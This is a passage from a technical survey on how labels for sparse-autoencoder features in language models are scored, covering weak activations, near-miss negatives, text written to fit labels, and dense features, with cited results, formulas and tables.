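The case for concentrating on strong activations is clearest in the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied. That model converts an SAE feature's contribution to the layer directly into a score for every possible next token. Apart from a rescaling step, this calculation is linear, so doubling the activation doubles the feature's effect on the scores.

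In a larger model, an activation's contribution passes through further layers before it reaches the output. Those layers might not respond to an activation below some threshold, or might respond no more to a very strong one than to a moderate one. Bricken and colleagues point out that large models also have many nearly linear paths to the output, and that an activation close enough to zero must have an effect close to zero. This applies to the faintest activations, but it doesn't show how the effect of an activation at a fifth of a feature's maximum compares with the effect of one at the maximum.

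They also removed their Arabic-script feature from passages where it was active at two levels, one about half the other. At both levels the feature had helped the model predict Arabic text, though less at the lower level. This doesn't show what effect the feature has when it is barely active and most of the tokens aren't Arabic.

If activation size is a fair guide to importance, the features that supply most of the activation matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured each feature's average share of the total activation on a token, across hundreds of SAEs, and found that the features with the largest shares were systematically less interpretable than the others. An average score that counts every feature equally can therefore be high even when the features that supply much of the activation have poor labels. But a feature's share of activation is still an indirect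 measure of its influence on the output.

### Removing or rounding off small activations

If weak activations are mostly noise from an imperfect dictionary, removing them should do little harm or even help. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested this with SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. The researchers trained the SAEs with one value of $k$, then tested them with others.

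Adding activations from largest to smallest steadily improved the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, up to the number of activations the SAE was trained to use. A few more still helped, but many more made the reconstruction substantially worse, although they harmed the model's predictions less. For SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty on activations, the reconstruction kept improving until it included every positive activation. So the smaller activations that an SAE learns to use carry information, and those it learns to discard are mostly noise.

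Weak activations may still be the least harmful to remove. Training an SAE with a light sparsity penalty and then dropping its smallest activations sometimes worked better than training a sparser one from the start. This fits what Templeton and colleagues found when they rounded small activations down to zero. But reconstruction error is a lenient test of what is lost because it depends on squared differences. If one activation is a tenth the size of another, dropping it adds only about a hundredth as much error, whereas a linear effect on the output would be a tenth as large. The experiments also ranked each activation against other features on the same token, so an activation that counted as small could still be among the strongest its own feature ever produces.

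Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed differences in strength by making every activation either 0 or 1. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. One non-binary feature illustrates their motivation, since it was active in comments inside Python code in the top seven deciles of its range, but in the lower deciles it was also active in many kinds of text unrelated to code.

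On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, binary features had better labels on average, even though the test drew examples from every decile. But replacing the original layer with the binary transcoder raised the model's loss more, so the discarded activation strengths had carried useful information. The binary transcoder also had more features that were active very often, including one active on over half of all tokens, and these tended to have poor labels. Weighting features by how often they were active eliminated the binary features' advantage and often reversed it. The researchers suspect that information from the weak activations had moved into these frequent features.

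The evidence for that explanation is mixed. In one run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, binary features kept their advantage after weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 in fuzzing and 0.70 against 0.67 in detection. Making activations binary also changes the strong ones, so the extra loss can't be attributed to weak activations alone.

Quirke and colleagues also tested whether features with poor labels matter less to the model. They sorted the features of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and set each group to zero in turn. Almost all the groups raised the loss by nearly the same amount, except for two groups with very high scores, which had a larger effect. Features with poor labels therefore mattered about as much as most others. Weak activations that don't fit a label could also matter to the model, but this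 experiment couldn't test that because binary features have no weak activations.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey reports preliminary tests on a four-layer model. He took a representative sample of tokens on which each SAE feature was active, then set the activation to zero or doubled it. Either change generally raised the model's loss more than other changes of matched size did. Most activations in such a sample are weak, so this is some evidence that weak activations aren't all noise. But because the results are averages, a few strong activations could account for much of the effect.

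*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that a full account of a feature must either explain why it was as active as it was or show that the strength doesn't matter. The researchers tested the second possibility on small circuits by restricting each unit to two values, one low and one high, and measuring the task loss. This directly tests whether a yes-or-no label could be enough, although it too changes strong and weak activations together.

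### Labels for what a feature does

Weak activations may look unrelated to a feature's label because the label describes the text that activates the feature rather than the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. It activates where such a word is likely to come next, in passages that can be about almost anything. A label based on those passages had a detection score of only 0.6.

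For such features, they wrote labels from effects instead. They increased the feature's activation at the end of ten prompts and showed the explainer which next tokens became more likely. To test the label $z$, they had the model continue 30 other prompts with and without the increase. A second language model then judged how likely the label was, given each continuation. The intervention score is the average difference:

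$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{text with the increase})-\log p(z\mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

Almost any feature would be easy to label if its activation were increased enough, because the model would keep producing the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the increase for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities shifted by a fixed amount.

SAE features had higher intervention scores than random directions, and real labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features. In the most closely examined layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Many features with poor input labels had effects that were easy to describe. Intervention scores were low throughout the early layers and higher in later ones, probably because later layers are closer to the output.

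This makes a low score on weak activations weaker evidence that they are meaningless, but it doesn't show what those activations do. The adjusted increase may be much larger than a typical weak activation, so the score describes what a feature can do when its activation is increased by that amount.

Strong activations can mislead in the same way. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features whose top examples are both about the colour green in computer code. Both were active when the model was asked for the colour of grass, but only one of them changed the answer from green to red when suppressed. The other was connected to later features that write colours as numeric codes. In ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify the one that affected the model's answer. With top examples alone, it scored 0.457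 on a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Top examples alone gave very little help, though ten groups is a small sample.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason. Ordinary text shows how a model responds to the combinations of activity that occur in that text. Setting one feature to zero can create a combination that never occurs, so in general no score based only on observed activations and outputs can determine the result. The information has to come from the model itself. To a first approximation, removing an activation $f$ of a feature with direction $d$ changes an output by

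$$-f\,(d\cdot g)$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in the layer's activity. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, this kind of calculation predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect. Predictions from a linear fit to observed activations were right in 17% to 35%.

A small change to a model's activity can affect its output more than a larger one, as one of their examples shows. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a standard importance test ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's activity only a quarter as much as removing the first. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results,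 so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### From image channels to sparse features

Bricken and colleagues' argument relies on strong activations of a feature having proportionally larger effects. By the formula, they do if $d\cdot g$ is about the same for every input, as it nearly is for the token scores of a one-layer model. In a larger model, $d\cdot g$ can vary. Weak activations will matter more than their size suggests if the model is more sensitive to the feature in ambiguous passages, where the feature also tends to be weak, and less if small values don't affect later layers.

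The percentages from ResNet-50 don't apply to SAE features. A channel's activation is an average over the whole image, so most images produce some activation and can contribute to the impact. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, and setting it to zero there changes nothing. For a feature active on one token in 10,000, the top 0.03% of tokens would include every token where it is active, so its top impact at that point would be 100%.

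A fair comparison would rank only the tokens on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on roughly 1,000 of 10 million tokens, its twenty strongest activations are the top 2%. If its activations followed an exponential distribution and its effects were proportional to them, those twenty would account for about 10% of its total effect. A label based on them could then miss most of what the feature does, even if every argument for the importance of strong activations were correct. The top examples could account for far more of the effect if the feature had a distinct group of activations much stronger than the rest.

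None of the SAE experiments above measured how much weak activations affect the model's output. Measuring this would require applying the gradient calculation, or ablating the feature, on tokens from each decile of the feature's activations, and reporting the effects both per token and in total. Dense features would be the most informative to start with because they are active on a large share of tokens, much as ResNet-50's channels are on images.

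## Testing explanations on newly written text and near misses

Sampling a feature's activations from every decile gives a fair estimate of a label's recall, but it can't reveal inputs that fit the label and don't activate the feature, because those inputs aren't in any decile. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" is active on only a third of harmful requests. All of its activating examples could still be harmful requests, and an auditor who relied on the feature would miss the other two thirds.

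Detection tests include silent passages partly to catch this kind of error, which lowers a label's precision. But researchers usually pick the silent passages at random, and few random passages fit any given label. Let $d$ be the share of passages that activate the feature, $R$ the share of activating passages that fit the label, and $q$ the share of silent passages that fit it. If the scorer applies the label perfectly,

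$$\text{precision}=\frac{Rd}{Rd+q(1-d)},\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{R+1-q}{2}$$

With $d$ = 0.001, $R$ = 1 and $q$ = 0.01, the balanced accuracy is 0.995 but the precision is 0.09, so ten of every eleven passages that fit the label do not activate the feature. Small tests will usually miss this problem. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten random non-activating sentences per feature, and with $q$ = 0.01 there is a 90% chance that none of the ten fits the label.

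### Sentences written to fit a label

The remedy is to start from the label and find or write text that fits it. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored best. They read a label as the claim that the neuron is active on all and only the text that refers to the label's concept. To test the "all" part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence around each one. They checked these sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. To test the "only" part, they had GPT-3.5 judge whether corpus text that activated the neuron fitted the label.

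The average precision of 0.64 means that more than a third of the sentences written to fit a label did not activate the neuron. Precision was higher, at 0.78, for labels about the form of words, such as their spelling. Recall averaged 0.50. A single number combining precision and recall for each label had a correlation of −0.1 with the original scores. Those scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, so this is weak evidence about scores in general, but within that range a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label.

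A neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on some sentences in which the day did not follow the word "on", but it did activate on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Sampling the neuron's activations could reveal the website names but not the sentences about days where it did not activate.

Written text can also expose errors of recall, where a neuron responds to text that its label doesn't cover. For a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "minor" and "major". The neuron responded about equally to both. They inspected 100 labels with recall errors, and at least six involved opposites like these. More often, the text that the label missed had a coherent subject unrelated to the label.

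### Testing a feature without its label

When text fits a label but the feature doesn't activate, the label may be too broad or the feature may be unreliable. Unreliability is a bigger concern for SAE features than for neurons, because an SAE approximates the model and can learn a feature badly. Tian and colleagues tested for unreliable features without using the label.

The researchers searched 2 million tokens for text that activated each feature and kept 15 excerpts, the ten strongest and five others sampled with a preference for stronger activations. Each excerpt had ten tokens on either side of the activating one. GPT-4.1-mini read the excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new texts with the same traits. The researchers then ran the new texts through the model and its SAE. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it, which is roughly the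 precision of a perfect label. In early trials, also giving GPT-4.1-mini an automated label made its texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Some features depend on more context than a short excerpt contains. Tian and colleagues therefore kept a feature only if it was active on at least 90% of its own shortened excerpts. They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B with about 1 million features, and 2,061 remained after filtering.

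Most of these features were reliable. Of the 1,347 with an automated label score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not activate on at least half of the new texts written to resemble their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, and eight had zero. Three of the eight zeros may be due to the test, because the new texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, with no earlier context. Label scores and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24.

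Blinded annotators checked whether the new texts were good enough for the test to be fair. They compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable and only one unrelated. They gave the same "indistinguishable" rating to 83% of 24 texts that did activate the feature. With samples this small, the two percentages are effectively equal. The annotators also rated all 16 texts written for some other feature as unrelated or only weakly related, so they weren't accepting everything.

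Sensitivity still leaves out much of the activation distribution. Two thirds of the excerpts were top examples, so the test mainly measures whether a feature responds to text similar to the examples that activate it most strongly. It also ignores how strongly the feature activates, so a feature that reached its maximum on the original excerpts and was barely active on the new texts would have a sensitivity of 1.

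### Wider dictionaries and larger active sets

Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. For SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with about 1 million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of smaller SAE, and it remained after they adjusted for how often the features were active. The real decline may be steeper, because their filter removed 51% of features from the narrowest Gemma dictionary and 79% from the widest, and the removed features had failed on their own excerpts.

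One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. A feature for mathematics may not activate on text about algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead, which lets the SAE represent the text with fewer features. A wider dictionary has room for more of these specialised features. The top examples of the mathematics feature would not show that it misses algebra.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that a larger $k$, rather than greater width, lowered sensitivity in SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input. They trained small SAEs on GPT-2, varied width and $k$ separately, and measured sensitivity as how often a feature stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Average sensitivity for "rare" features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, but varied by only 0.02 between dictionaries of 3,072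 and 12,288 features. These "rare" features were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which is common by the standards of most SAEs.

Tian and colleagues had found the opposite effect of $k$. At a given width, sensitivity generally rose with the number of active features per token, and the SAE types they tested included the one used in the GPT-2 study. The two studies differed in the kind of rewritten text and, for the most part, in dictionary width, so neither result refutes the other. The GPT-2 study also used dictionaries far too small to rule out a decline at 1 million features.

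Weak activations often disappear when a passage is paraphrased. This type of SAE sets every feature below the $k$th largest score to zero, so a slight change in wording can turn off a feature just above the cutoff. In the group of activations closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest above it. Activations near the cutoff are weak relative to other features on the same input, but not necessarily relative to the same feature's activations on other inputs. Some features also track exact wording, so they should turn off when the wording changes. Even so, a label that describes only the meaning of a passage will often be wrong about activations this close to the cutoff.

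### Silent text from similar features

Absorption can produce hard negatives in natural text. A passage that activates the algebra feature but not the mathematics feature is a near miss, because the label "mathematics" would lead a scorer to predict that the mathematics feature is active. In 2024, EleutherAI tested a similar idea by replacing random non-activating passages with top-activating examples from the ten features whose directions were most similar to the original feature's. Balanced accuracy dropped from above 0.8 to about chance. However, similar features are often active on the same text, and the researchers didn't remove passages that also activated the original feature. The scorer would have been marked wrong for correct answers on those passages, so the true drop was probably smaller.

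Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided that problem by using only negative passages that did not activate the original feature. They took 100 random features from an SAE on each of eight language models. Two other models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, wrote labels from both top examples and a spread of weaker ones, and each tested the other's labels. The activating test passages came from all four quartiles. The score is the probability that the tester rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the results for the two model families with more than one size.

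| Model | Qwen's labels: random silent text | Qwen's labels: near misses | Mistral's labels: random silent text | Mistral's labels: near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

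Across all eight models, near misses lowered average accuracy from 0.79 to 0.68 for Qwen's labels and from 0.76 to 0.68 for Mistral's. Roughly a third of the apparent accuracy above chance came from random text being easy to rule out. The labels still did clearly better than chance, so they captured something specific to the feature. The drop was somewhat larger for the larger models in each family, but their dictionaries were also wider, and a wider dictionary may contain closer neighbours.

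Many features have neighbours that could share their label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 different labels among those that experts had written by hand for 722 SAE features. Experts gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features from two models and many layers. The label could be accurate for each of them, since several layers may well represent plurals. Repetition within a single layer is more suspicious. Ten features at the same point in a model had the label "she", and if each is active on a different subset of the word's uses, the label has low precision for all ten.

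McCann proposes scoring a label on pairs of passages, one that activates the feature but not its neighbour and one that does the reverse. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet scored any labels this way. Near misses can also be found without using neighbouring features. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used similarity to select sentences that did not activate the feature, and found that these exposed wrong labels more effectively. They say automated labels tend to be too broad.

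Harder non-activating examples could also change which labels look best. Paulo and colleagues compared narrow and broad labels using random passages on which the feature was inactive, and they write that the choice of non-activating examples needs refinement. A fair comparison needs both near misses and weak activations, because random inactive text favours broad labels and a test with near misses but only top activations would favour narrow ones.

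### Objections to generated text

Text written by a language model might be unlike anything in the corpus, in which case a feature's failure to activate on it might mean little. The blinded ratings address much of this concern for Tian and colleagues' test, but people judge what a passage means and may not notice details that affect the model. For example, in around 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and these texts failed to activate it more often. Most of them still activated it, so this explains only part of the low sensitivity. The concern doesn't apply to the near-miss results, because every passage came from existing articles.

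Vague labels are a harder problem. More than 30% of the labels that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". One example is "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", which could mean words that begin with those two letters or all words with a negative prefix, such as "un" or "in". The model that writes the test text has to choose a meaning, and its choice affects the score. Given the label "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5 listed five words for appreciation, ten for importance and five for overlooking. A neuron that responded only to importance would get a precision of 0.5 from that list, but a different proportion of importance words would change that figure.

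The writer's choice of sentences can also hide errors in a label. In EleutherAI's example of a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a writer given the label "the word stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop". These would all activate the feature, so the label would look perfect. When EleutherAI had a model write ten examples for each of 300 labels, many labels produced text that did not activate the feature, but it couldn't tell how often the writer was the cause. Using several writers, or asking one to cover each sense separately, would show how much the score depends on the writer's choices.

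Even a well-balanced list doesn't estimate precision on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues' method gives "indispensable" the same weight as "key", although "key" is far more common. A neuron that missed only the unusual words could do badly on their test and still be right nearly every time its label applied in a real corpus. The corpus figure is the relevant one for searching ordinary documents. Rare cases matter more when a feature is meant to catch unusually worded harmful requests, and generating text is a practical way to get enough of them.

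## Features that are active on a large share of inputs

Some SAE features are active on a tenth of all tokens or more, so anyone who lists the active features in an ordinary sentence will come across them. A wrong label on one of these features will mislead more people than one on a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, which few people will see. Top examples also cover far less of what these common features do. In 10 million tokens, a feature that is active on 10% of them has a million activations, and its twenty strongest are the top 0.002%.

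### Counting dense features

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) measured density on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. Densities span several orders of magnitude, so a histogram of them needs a logarithmic scale. Most features have low densities, and the dense ones form a thin tail on the right.

The size of that tail depends on the type of SAE and on how many features it activates per token. In June 2024, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic compared four training runs. One used a gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

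| SAE | Active features per token | Features active on over 1% of tokens | Features active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 50 largest activations | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| Keeps the 20 largest activations | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

In another run, which kept the 100 largest activations, dozens of features were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. Some runs had several features active on 20% to 50% of tokens. In SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of features (fewer than 80) were active on more than 10% of tokens. Features active on more than 50% are rarer still. Quirke and colleagues found no features above 10% in an ordinary transcoder on one layer of SmolLM2-135M.

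Dense features make up a tiny share of an SAE's dictionary but a larger share of its activity. Figures in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) imply that about 105 of the 16,384 features in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B were each active on more than 10% of tokens. Adding up features' densities gives the average number of them active on a token, so these 105 must account for more than ten active features on an average token.

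### By-products of training or real signals

In a 2025 update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain how training can produce dense features. Their SAEs incur a penalty for every active feature. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the average penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Three features with densities of 10% cost as much as one with 28% and two with 1%. The penalty limits the total but not how unequal the densities are, so a dense feature will survive if it helps the SAE rebuild the model's activity.

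They then added a term that grows with the square of the density:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

When $p_0$ is 10%, the penalty is $0.6\lambda$ for the three equal features and about $1.09\lambda$ for the unequal ones. The new penalty largely eliminated dense features, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

Smith and colleagues weren't sure this was an improvement, because training might just have split each dense feature into several sparser ones that were equally hard to interpret. A comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes this penalty, raises a related objection. If dense features are the axes of a signal the model uses all the time, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model.

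Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the model's own activity. They took an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of all its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features.

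This is good evidence that training doesn't create dense features out of nothing, but weaker evidence that each one means something, because the dense directions probably carried much more of the layer's activity than the comparison directions. An SAE might need dense features to reconstruct any signal that large, whatever it represents.

Many dense features also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Most features with a density above 30% had a close opposite. Because an SAE activation can't be negative, the SAE needs two features, $\max(0,s)$ and $\max(0,-s)$, to represent a signal $s$ that can be positive or negative. If $s$ is positive about half the time, each feature is active on about half of all tokens.

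*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that the two features in a pair are never active together. It also reports that the dense features of SAEs trained from different random starts cover the same space but divide it differently. A single dense feature might therefore be an arbitrary mixture of several signals, which would make it hard to label even if each signal had a clear meaning.

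### Roles of dense features

Sun and colleagues looked for such signals in SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified six kinds of dense feature.

| Kind | What its activity follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with distance above 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current subject, which differs from text to text | Adding the feature's direction steers the model's writing towards that subject |
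| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | 40% of dense features in layer 25; removing some of them changes how uncertain the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 21 dense features in layer 25, about 20% of the total |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts activity with a score of about 0.8 in early layers, where chance is 0.5 |
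| Principal-component | The direction along which the layer's activity varies most | Usually one opposite pair per layer, with no clear meaning |

Some of these criteria are lenient. A rank correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in a feature's activity unexplained, so "position" only partly describes a feature that barely meets that threshold. Even with these criteria, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

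Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of many layers. They found plausible interpretations for six, including features for content words, newlines and commas. Because the transcoder had 30 million features, they might have expected training to split these broad features into narrower ones. It did not, and they took this as a sign that all ten have some interpretable role. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they found no opposite pairs.

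### What the strongest examples leave out

The strongest examples of a dense feature can suggest a narrow subject even when the feature tracks something that varies gradually throughout the text. One feature in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B tracks the beginnings of sentences and is also strongly active on topic sentences, which introduce a paragraph's main idea. Someone who saw mostly topic sentences among its top examples might label it "statements of a main idea" and miss its activity at the start of other sentences. If a feature tracks the model's uncertainty, its strongest examples might all come from lists of names, because names are hard to predict. The label "lists of names" would fit those examples but leave out the feature's activity on most other text, where the model is moderately uncertain.

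A label that describes only a feature's strongest activations can miss most of its activity. Suppose a signal follows a bell curve centred on zero and a feature represents its positive half, so the feature is active on half of all tokens. A label that perfectly identifies the strongest 1% of the activations covers less than 4% of the feature's summed activation. The label's correlation with the feature is 0.30 over all tokens, but 0.94 in a sample made up half of those strongest tokens and half of random ones.

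Context-binding features cause a different problem, because their apparent subject depends on which text the examples come from. Feature 7541 in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos in one text and facts about healthcare in another. A language model wrote specific labels, such as mentions of the rock band Greta Van Fleet, when given five examples from a single text. When the examples came from five different texts, its labels were vague, such as references to specific named entities. If most of the top examples come from a few documents, the label may describe those documents rather than the feature.

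Examples from the same text would share a subject for almost any feature, so Sun and colleagues also tested how the features affect the model's output. They had Gemma 2 2B continue a text while adding the direction of one feature from an opposite pair. A language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled more. For the eleven pairs that responded most reliably, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The features' effects therefore seem to depend on the current text, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each feature represents one general property too abstract to describe.

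### Density and interpretability scores

Smith and colleagues found that interpretability scores fell as feature density rose in SAEs at every sparsity level they tried. They tested examples from across the activation range as well as top examples, so the decline isn't due to testing only strong activations.

An unweighted average hides most of this decline. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly all the features in an SAE each respond to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while a few dense, uninterpretable features reconstruct the model's activations. The average score would be excellent, yet most of the features active on any given token would be uninterpretable. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by feature density. In their comparison of SAE types, the unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, while the weighted ones generally fell as SAEs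 used more features per token.

The binary features that Quirke and colleagues trained mostly lost their advantage under this weighting. The one active on over half of all tokens shows why, since it was active in passages about weight loss, a cyclone and the visitor centre of the US Capitol, which have no visible connection.

The tests may also lower the scores of dense features. Detection needs passages in which the feature is never active. If a feature were active on a random 10% of tokens, it would be inactive throughout only about 3% of 32-token passages and almost no 256-token passages. Real activations tend to cluster, so more inactive passages exist, but they may be unusual in ways unrelated to the label. Predicting the activation on each token would avoid this problem.

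Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar link between density and interpretability outside language. Boltz-1 predicts protein structure from inputs that include amino acid sequences. The SAE has 2,048 features and keeps the 256 largest activations at each position, so the average feature is active on 12.5% of positions. A typical feature here would count as dense by the 10% rule.

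In an early comparison, the researchers ended up with features from a high-frequency band. They write that almost none of the features in that band was "crisply interpretable", but they give no count. They then sampled less frequent features and ran the intruder test on them decile by decile, with a language model as the judge. Only 17 of 141 passed, meaning the judge found the intruder in at least half of the trials.

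The judge seems to have relied mostly on which amino acids were marked. It was right in 34.3% of trials, while a simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids was right in 36.3%. A dense feature that tracked a protein's shape could therefore fail this test and still be meaningful.

The features that passed also differed in how well their weak activations matched their strong ones. One responds most strongly to the amino acid glutamine and another to leucine. At a threshold of 15% of its maximum, each is active on about half of all occurrences of its amino acid. But at that threshold, 67% of the leucine feature's activity falls on leucine, while only 8% of the glutamine feature's falls on glutamine. For ten features like the glutamine one, Jedryszek and Crook scored a prediction based only on the preferred amino acid. The median correlation was 0.08 on random stretches of protein and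 0.47 on an even mix of top and random stretches.

### Density, magnitude and mixed subjects

A feature's density is distinct from how much its activations vary in strength and from whether it is polysemantic, though these properties are easy to confuse. The activations of a binary feature are all equally strong, yet some binary features are dense and hard to label. A feature that activates on commas is also dense, but it has a single, clear subject. A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text is polysemantic however often it is active.

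Extreme differences in activation strength can also affect scores when no features are dense. Language models often produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, at particular tokens, such as the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan found that, in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activity lay along a single direction, mainly because of these values. SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations used dozens of features to reconstruct this direction, and most of these features differed between training runs.

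These features also dominated standard importance rankings, which are based on how much the model's predictions get worse when a feature is removed. Delisle and Tan therefore removed the dominant direction before training new SAEs and added it back to the output afterwards. They compared detection scores for the 100 most important features of the old and new SAEs. On Pythia-1.4B, the average score rose from 0.551, close to chance, to 0.732 for labels written by Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.669 to 0.743 for labels written by Mistral Small 24B.

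Scores also rose on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the other two Pythia models tested, and slightly on Gemma 2 9B, but they fell on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Removing the direction changed both the features the SAE learned and which ones ranked as most important, so the gains don't mean that the same features became easier to label.

These results also don't show that dense features lower the scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features that reconstruct the dominant direction are sparse, because they are active almost only on the first token of a text. If such a feature is also weakly active on other tokens, its top examples could all come from first tokens and omit the rest of its activity, even though its density is low.

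## Whether larger models have more features that top examples misrepresent

Scoring on top examples can make labels for dense features, and for features with mixed weak activations, look better than they are. This biases a comparison between two models only if one has more of these features than the other. The hypothesis is that larger models have a larger share of features with broad or dense activity. If so, average scores on top examples would stay level as models grow, while average scores over the full activation range would fall.

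### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose that labels for narrow features score 0.90 whether the test uses top examples or examples from every decile. Labels for broad features also score 0.90 on top examples, but only 0.55 across deciles. If $s$ is the share of broad features, the average scores are

$$A_{\text{top}}=0.90,\qquad A_{\text{decile}}=0.90(1-s)+0.55s=0.90-0.35s$$

In a small model where 10% of features are broad, explanations score 0.90 on top examples and 0.865 across deciles. In a larger model where 30% are broad, they score 0.90 and 0.795. The top-example scores alone would make the two models look equally interpretable.

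These shares are plausible for neurons, but in the wide Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, fewer than 0.06% of SAE features were active on more than 10% of tokens. If only those features counted as broad, tripling their share to 0.18% would lower the decile average by about 0.0004, too little for any test to detect.

The same change is visible when each feature is weighted by its density. Suppose dense features are active on 20% of tokens and the others on 0.02%. Tripling the share of dense features from 0.06% to 0.18% lowers the weighted decile score from 0.77 to 0.68. For SAE features, the hypothesis therefore matters mainly to people who read the features active on a given token, unless many sparser features also have weak activations that don't fit their labels.

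### Neurons in larger language models

The oldest evidence is from 2023, when Bills and colleagues found that explanations of neurons scored lower in larger models. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Atkinson and Feucht's account gives the scores by model size or separates random-only from top-and-random scoring, so we can't tell from the drop whether the two scoring methods diverged.

Scores were lower in later layers, and larger models usually have more layers, so an average over a whole model mixes the effect of size with the effect of depth.

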